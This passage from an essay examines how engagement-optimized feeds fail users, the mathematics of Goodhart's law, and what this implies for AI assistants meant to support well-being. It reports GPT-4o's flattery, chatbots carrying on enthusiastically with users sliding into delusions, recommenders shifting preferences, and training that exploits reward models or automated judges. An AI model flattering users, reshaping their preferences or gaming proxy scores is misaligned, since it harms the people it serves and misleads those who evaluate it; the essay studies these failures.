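Critics of Farrell and Fourcade disagree about how new this is. danah boyd, a researcher at Microsoft, sees it largely as a continuation of high modernism and thinks the main question is whose interests a system serves. *The Structuring Work of Algorithms* (boyd, 2023) discusses software that assigns shifts to workers. The software could give weight to the hours and colleagues that workers prefer. But because employers buy it, it often keeps workers below the hours that would entitle them to benefits and gives them little notice of their shifts.

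The record on feeds partly supports boyd. Platforms could already use the same kind of software to give much more weight to survey answers or reliable sources. But even a charity with good intentions could mistake engagement for benefit. A company can make that mistake, serve the wrong interest, or do both.

Törnberg and Uitermark (2025) offer a different reading in *Seeing Like a Platform*. They argue that those in power now treat society as something alive to be "herded and nudged", rather than as a machine to build from blueprints. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *'Seeing Like a Platform'*, Törnberg says platforms have adopted the very ideas Scott favoured, such as order that grows from the bottom up. These ideas have their own blind spots, because systems without formal institutions often end up with a few people in control.

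Törnberg's counterexample is Wikipedia, which people often praise for organizing itself. He finds that it works because it has many rules and a good deal of bureaucracy, which keep it open and democratic. If he is right, giving users' spontaneous reactions more influence won't repair a feed, because users would need some institution through which to argue about its goals.

Feeds combine planned and emergent order. Which post a particular person sees depends on the reactions of millions of people, not on a planner's choice, but a small group of employees decides which reactions count and by how much. Scott's criticism applies to that decision, and Törnberg's applies to the belief that the result must be what people want.

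Janeway points out that Farrell and Fourcade seem to have Western capitalist countries in mind, and that their account would look different in China or Russia. This matters for the argument about exit, because a state that controlled the platforms could add the coercion that feeds elsewhere lack. Janeway also wondered in 2023 whether society was beginning to push back. Since then, two American juries have found against Meta, the European Commission has challenged the design of its feeds, and Australia has restricted teenagers' accounts. Users have more power to resist than the peasants in Scott's worst cases, but they exercise much of that power through institutions that take years to act.

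### Whether beating random choice is enough

An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender objected in an online discussion that critics had never explained what was wrong. The engineer argued that people clearly prefer recommendations from Netflix or YouTube to a random selection, so the systems already serve their users in a basic sense. The engineer added that anyone who wants more should say how to measure it, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a change is an improvement.

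Personalized feeds do better than random choice, and the Netflix estimates support this, but a feed can beat random choice and still be worse for people than something else the company could offer. The Twitter audit measured this kind of misalignment by comparing the algorithm's feed with a chronological one. People liked the algorithm's choices slightly more overall but liked its political choices less.

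A single measure of misalignment is harder to find. People who left Facebook felt slightly better, yet people ask for large sums to leave it. Docherty and Biega cite a review that found 45 versions of just one broad conception of well-being, that it consists in living well rather than feeling good, and 63 ways to measure them. The engineer is right that this makes progress hard to judge, but it also means a company can't show that its feed is good for people by pointing to engagement.

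Particular failures are easier to establish. When people clicked on YouTube videos that turned out not to show what they wanted, clicks were a bad measure on any theory of well-being. Béjar's team asked teenagers and learned that some were receiving unwanted sexual advances, which didn't require a complete theory of well-being either.

The engineer also argued that Netflix depends on subscriptions rather than viewing, so its interests match its customers' unless people pay for things they don't want. This is a good reason to worry less about Netflix than about feeds that earn money from each ad a person sees. But people can keep paying out of habit, and a subscription shows only that they expect some benefit, not that the recommendations benefit them as much as they could.

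The engineer imagined that recommendations based on what people say they want led more of them to cancel, and asked whether this would show that they had never really wanted the service. They might have found the new recommendations dull, or found it easier to stop doing something they already wanted to do less. We can't tell which from cancellations alone, but asking the people who left can help, as it did when most of those paid to leave Facebook in 2018 said that leaving had been good for them.

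## Whether the record carries over to AI meant to help people flourish

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want their chatbots to be good for users, and some researchers now propose training AI to support users' long-term well-being. Whether the feeds' failures are a warning for such systems depends on why the feeds failed.

| Explanation | What went wrong with feeds | Forecast for AI meant to help people |
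|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Companies earned money from attention, whether or not users benefited | AI sold or run on other terms should do better |
| Measurement | Companies could record clicks and visits but not benefit | Good intentions won't be enough |
| Strong optimization | A system that pushes hard on any imperfect measure also picks out the measure's errors | Better measures will help, but only up to a point |

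### Whether advertising is to blame

Advertising explains part of the record well, including why YouTube optimizes for watching and Facebook for interaction. But it can't have been necessary for GPT-4o's flattery, because OpenAI released the flattering version in April 2025, nine months before it announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT. Money may still have played a part, since the company wanted people to like its product and come back.

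Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that other ways of earning money can distort a chatbot too. A company that charges by use earns more when a conversation drags on, and a retention target gives staff a reason to keep people talking when they would be better off stopping. Under a flat monthly fee, long conversations cost the company money, but it still needs people to renew. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* treats competition itself as a kind of optimization. On that view, a company with good motives may lose out to rivals that score better on whatever the market rewards.

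Ranking by behaviour can also go wrong when nobody is selling anything. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) discusses MusicLab, an experiment in which people listened to songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier participants' downloads. A few songs came to dominate, but which ones varied between identical runs, and a song's quality was a poor guide to its success. Lerman argues that, even without bad motives, pursuing accurate predictions is enough to make social feeds favour quick reactions over considered judgments, because quick reactions are easier to predict.

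If a feed that served people better were valuable and easy to build, some company would presumably have built it. Vendrov and Nixon, in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, conclude from this that the research needed is too hard and risky for companies to fund, and that much of the benefit would go to others than the company that funded it. They put the chance that their model is badly wrong at about 30 percent. A cleaner test of the advertising explanation would randomly assign people to the same chatbot with or without ads, then compare how the company's later changes affected each group.

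### What selection does to a flawed measure

Suppose a system scores each item by its true value to a person plus an error:

score = value + error

Suppose also that value and error are independent, and that each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Since the two vary equally, each makes up half of an item's score on average, so an item that scores p has an expected value of p/2. The table shows the average results when the system picks the highest-scoring item.

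| Items to choose from | Winner's score | Winner's value | Value of the truly best item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

A wider choice still helps the user here, but the score overstates the winner's value by 1.1 with ten items and by 3.4 with a million. A company that watches only the score will therefore think it is doing far more good than it is.

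The share of a high score that is error depends on how large the errors tend to be. The expected value of an item that scores p is p times the variance of value, divided by the combined variance of value and error. If value has a variance of 1 and error has a variance of only 0.1, about 91 percent of a high score is value, on average. Bounded errors are also fairly harmless, but only if the bound is small compared with the scores. If no error can exceed 1, for example, an item that scores 6 must be worth at least 5.

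Heavy-tailed errors, which are extreme far more often than a bell curve would predict, are worse. Suppose that one item in 10,000, perhaps a post that starts a furious argument, gets an extra 20 points regardless of its value. A million items will include about a hundred of these, and they will take roughly the top hundred places. Their average value is about 0, the same as for items picked at random.

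*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out how selective a system can safely be when value has an upper limit and errors follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed pattern. As a rough rule, if score and value have a correlation of 0.9, the system shouldn't select more narrowly than the top half. At 0.99 it can select the top 14 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995. X's feed shows 35 posts out of a few thousand candidates, or about 1 percent.

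Nobody has shown that the errors in feeds follow a power law. A few of Facebook's ranking scores were enormously high in 2019, but that doesn't reveal how much of each score was error.

Whether the errors are independent of value matters at least as much as their shape. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a mathematical post on the forum LessWrong, notes that if they are independent, selecting for a high score never does worse on average than choosing at random. Yet Twitter users wanted the algorithm's political posts less than those in their chronological feeds. A chronological feed isn't a random selection, but the result suggests that the errors weren't independent. An obvious reason is that publishers and politicians learn what earns a high score and write posts to match.

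*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that such dependence can do damage even without heavy tails. In one example, the score is exactly right for very good and very bad items but has large random errors for middling ones, so the highest scores go almost entirely to middling items. The paper suggests that dependence could explain why training language models too hard on a learned reward made their output worse in a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues, even though the errors of such rewards appear to have light tails. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Majka and El-Mhamdi find that dependence doesn't change the kind of failure when value and error both have light tails. It can still change how valuable the selected items are, as in the example above.

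The mathematics supports optimizing a proxy less where its errors are large or where people can target the score, and checking the highest-scoring items separately. It doesn't support a general rule that optimizing a proxy eventually does harm.

### How many people it takes to detect a benefit

A company could avoid proxies by asking people about their lives and keeping the changes that help. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations (SD), with the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, an experiment needs about

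people per group = 2 × (2.8 / d)²

An experiment needs roughly 4,400 people per group to detect an effect of 0.06 SD, the effect of leaving Facebook before the 2020 election. Detecting an effect half that size takes about 17,400 per group, because halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. A large AI company has hundreds of millions of users and could run such experiments all year.

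These experiments would measure only an average effect after several weeks. Testing whether a change helps one half of users 0.06 SD more than the other half takes 17,400 people per group, and personalization depends on many much finer distinctions. If a new model were better by 0.06 SD because of a hundred small differences in how it replies, each contributing equally, detecting any one of them would take about 44 million people per group. No experiment of this kind could identify which reply on which evening helped a particular person.

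Researchers in machine learning call this the credit-assignment problem. Anderson and colleagues argue that when feedback is late and sparse, training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful, which for chatbots is approval of the latest reply. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, by Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026), adds that AI is only one of many influences on people's lives, and that findings about long-term effects usually arrive after a model is finished and rarely affect how companies train the next one. The paper treats recommender systems as a precedent. Platforms moved from optimizing for clicks to optimizing for "long-term value", but mostly defined it as retention.

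Well-being surveys are therefore better suited to choosing between versions of a model than to scoring replies. But if a company tests 20 equally good versions on 4,400 people each and launches the one with the best survey results, that version will on average seem about 0.03 SD better than the rest, purely by chance. Testing the winner again on new people would expose this.

### Whether recommenders make people easier to predict

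Comparing people's answers before and after they use a product assumes that the product hasn't changed what they want. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in his book *Human Compatible* that recommenders do change it. A system that maximizes clicks can find what a person likes, but it can also change the person into someone whose clicks are easier to predict. Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so such a system may push its users towards extremes.

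Suppose someone clicks only on cooking videos on half of their visits and only on football videos on the other half, in an order the system can't predict. Whichever it recommends, it gets a click half the time. If a month of only football videos made this person always click on football, the system would get twice as many clicks from then on. A system that maximizes only the next click gains nothing from that month, but one that maximizes clicks over a year gains a lot.

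Feeds that score posts by a person's predicted immediate reactions don't plan in this way. But companies also compare versions of a feed over weeks or months and keep those that people use more. A version that made people more predictable could win such a test even if no person or software planned that effect.

Micah Carroll and colleagues studied the problem with simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They judged recommendations by both the users' initial preferences and the preferences users ended up with.

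| Recommender | Score by final preferences | Score by original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Penalized for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The ordinary recommender looked better to the users it had changed, but had no value by their original standards. El-Mhamdi and Hoang got a similar result in a toy model where people's tastes drift towards what they have already seen. They picked the highest-scoring of 100,000 recommenders on a measure that underestimated this drift. The measure had a 0.8 correlation with true satisfaction, yet the recommender they picked delivered less than 2 percent of the satisfaction that the best one would have given.

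These simulations show that the mechanism is possible, but the simulated users changed because the researchers had built them to. Field experiments show that ranking can shift some attitudes a little. In an experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, showing people fewer hostile political posts improved their feelings towards the other party and, as The Decoder reported, showing them more worsened those feelings. X's personalized feed also moved some users' opinions in a conservative direction. But Stray and colleagues list experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which limiting reshared posts or showing people less from like-minded sources had no effect on political attitudes.

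None of these experiments tested whether users became easier to predict, which is the distinctive part of Russell's claim. A company could test this by keeping some users on a chronological feed for a year, then comparing how well the same model predicted them and users of the engagement-optimized feed. Even if the second group were more predictable, optimizing for engagement might not be the cause. Lerman cites research in which people given more information relied more on quick rules of thumb and became more predictable, so a crowded feed might have that effect whatever it was optimizing. Vendrov and Nixon, who had blamed recommenders for addiction and radicalization, added a note in 2021 that the evidence for such harms was "quite weak and speculative".

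Russell's remedy, according to Quanta Magazine (2020), is to build machines that try to satisfy human preferences but remain uncertain what those are and look to people for guidance. That would make AI more cautious, but a machine can change people's preferences while learning them, and its designers would have to decide whether the earlier or later preferences count. Penalizing every change wouldn't solve this, because good teaching also changes what students want.

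### What an assistant can do that a feed can't

AI assistants have advantages over feeds. They can ask people about their goals, remember those goals for months, and explain a suggestion so that people can object to it. They can also refuse a request or suggest stopping for the night, whereas a feed keeps supplying posts.

These abilities help most with measurement. Someone who told an assistant in January that they wanted to learn Spanish can report in June whether they learned it, which a record of clicks does not show. Anderson and colleagues want companies to reward such delayed outcomes, including progress towards goals and fewer regrets. They would also let users choose whether the assistant should carry out requests, think a problem through with them, or challenge them. An assistant that challenges a user would have to give its reasons, and the user could overrule it.

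But an assistant will use these abilities well only if its training rewards that. Anderson and colleagues describe press reports of people who slid into delusions over days of conversation. Some told the chatbot they were under growing stress or asked it for a sanity check, and it carried on as enthusiastically as before. They also cite an experiment in which people readily followed a chatbot's personal advice but were no better off for it.

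Assistants may be riskier than feeds in two ways. A feed chooses from existing posts, while an assistant can write almost anything, so there are far more errors that optimization can find. Assistants also do things that people used to do for themselves. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who became more productive early on but gradually lost the expertise they needed to check the AI's work. A doctor could correctly rate every answer as helpful and still lose that expertise.

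Vendrov and Nixon are also concerned that tools for serving people's long-term goals can be used for other purposes. A company that can reduce the anger in a feed can also increase it, and an assistant that knows someone's deepest aims is well placed to sell them things.

### Feeds built on considered preferences

In several recent experiments, researchers have tried to give people the feed they would choose on reflection. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) built a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that occasionally asks people, as they scroll, whether they want more of what they are watching. If someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, the extension may suggest avoiding such clips in future. It then adds videos to the feed and removes others, and imitates the person's viewing behaviour to train YouTube's recommender on the new preference.

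Fifteen people took part for ten days. Some had the full system, and the others could set the same kinds of preferences but had to remember to do so.

| | With prompts | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to preferences per person | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Share of videos people wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |

People rated the two versions about equally easy to use. The difference in how much they changed their preferences fits the evidence that few people use controls unless something reminds them to. With 15 participants, however, the size of the benefit is very uncertain, and getting the videos they want doesn't necessarily make people's lives better.

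*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested feeds built from interviews about what people wanted. Participants preferred these feeds to a baseline 48 percent of the time, preferred the baseline 29 percent of the time, and otherwise had no preference. Among people who instead specified their feed through a structured manual process, 33 percent preferred the result and 28 percent preferred the baseline. Interviews seem to help people say what they want, which is encouraging for assistants, but participants still preferred the baseline more than a quarter of the time.

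Feeds could change a lot if people set the weights of different values themselves. When people did this in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, the resulting order of posts had no correlation with the engagement ranking. The existing feeds expressed values with a personal focus much more strongly than values with a social focus. None of these studies shows that people who got the feed they asked for were happier, healthier or better informed months later.

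### Benchmarks of flourishing

Researchers have begun to score chatbots on whether they support human flourishing. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) introduced a benchmark for this, which the technology company Gloo commissioned to set a higher standard for AI models. Its creators call it a starting point rather than a definitive solution.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger effort, with 809 measures of behaviour drawn from 26 earlier benchmarks in areas such as learning, relationships, health and money. A language model plays a teenager or an adult in a six-turn conversation with the chatbot being tested, and another model judges whether the chatbot did something beneficial or avoided something harmful. Across 48,540 conversations, ten leading models showed the beneficial behaviour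 in 68.7 percent of tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1 percent. The majority of human experts agreed with the judge in 83.3 percent of the cases they reviewed, compared with about half expected by chance.

The simulated users were pressing the models towards bad behaviour, so these figures don't mean that chatbots harm people in almost half of ordinary conversations. The benchmark also measures how the chatbot behaves, not how the person fares afterwards. For instance, it counts guiding a student's reasoning as good and doing the task without teaching anything as bad. That is sensible for a student who wants to learn, but less so for someone who just needs the answer and has other things to learn that day.

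A benchmark like this is useful for finding faults before they reach millions of people. But if companies train their models to score well on it, it becomes another proxy, and training can exploit the automated judge's errors. Keeping some tests secret and following real users over time would help show whether a higher score still meant a better chatbot.

### Choosing a measure of well-being

*A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* argues that every ethical AI system should have the implicit objective of enhancing human well-being. Stray and others have called for recommenders to consider well-being too, and Denton and colleagues quote their view that most remain "myopic". The largest test so far, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, found no detectable effect on well-being.

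A plausible stand-in for well-being, such as lower exposure to toxic content, can improve while well-being itself gets worse. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) followed 664 people who used Facebook, X and Reddit on computers. For six weeks, a browser extension hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group. That group's symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 SD and their loneliness by 0.34 SD. Hiding a similar number of posts at random had no such effect.

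The researchers think that hostile posts often come from friends or political allies, and that hiding them therefore cut people off from what those around them were discussing. The harm was larger for people who saw more posts from peers, which supports this explanation. The study is small, and within its margin of error the effect on symptoms could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.25 SD. In the Challenge, a ranking that moved toxic posts down instead of hiding them left well-being unchanged. Still, a company that used "less hostility" as its measure of users' good would have counted the experiment as a success.

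Anderson and colleagues propose that each provider offer at least one widely accessible mode trained and tested for long-term well-being, which is more modest than making well-being the goal of all AI. People would choose this mode for themselves, which is meant to avoid paternalism. Denton and colleagues also raise this problem, and they ask developers to state whose welfare they are optimizing, over what period and by which values.

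But people may not choose such a mode. Few users use the controls on a feed, and many people would rather keep talking to a chatbot that flatters them. Making the mode the default would reach many more people, including those who gain most from being challenged, but then the company would have decided for them.
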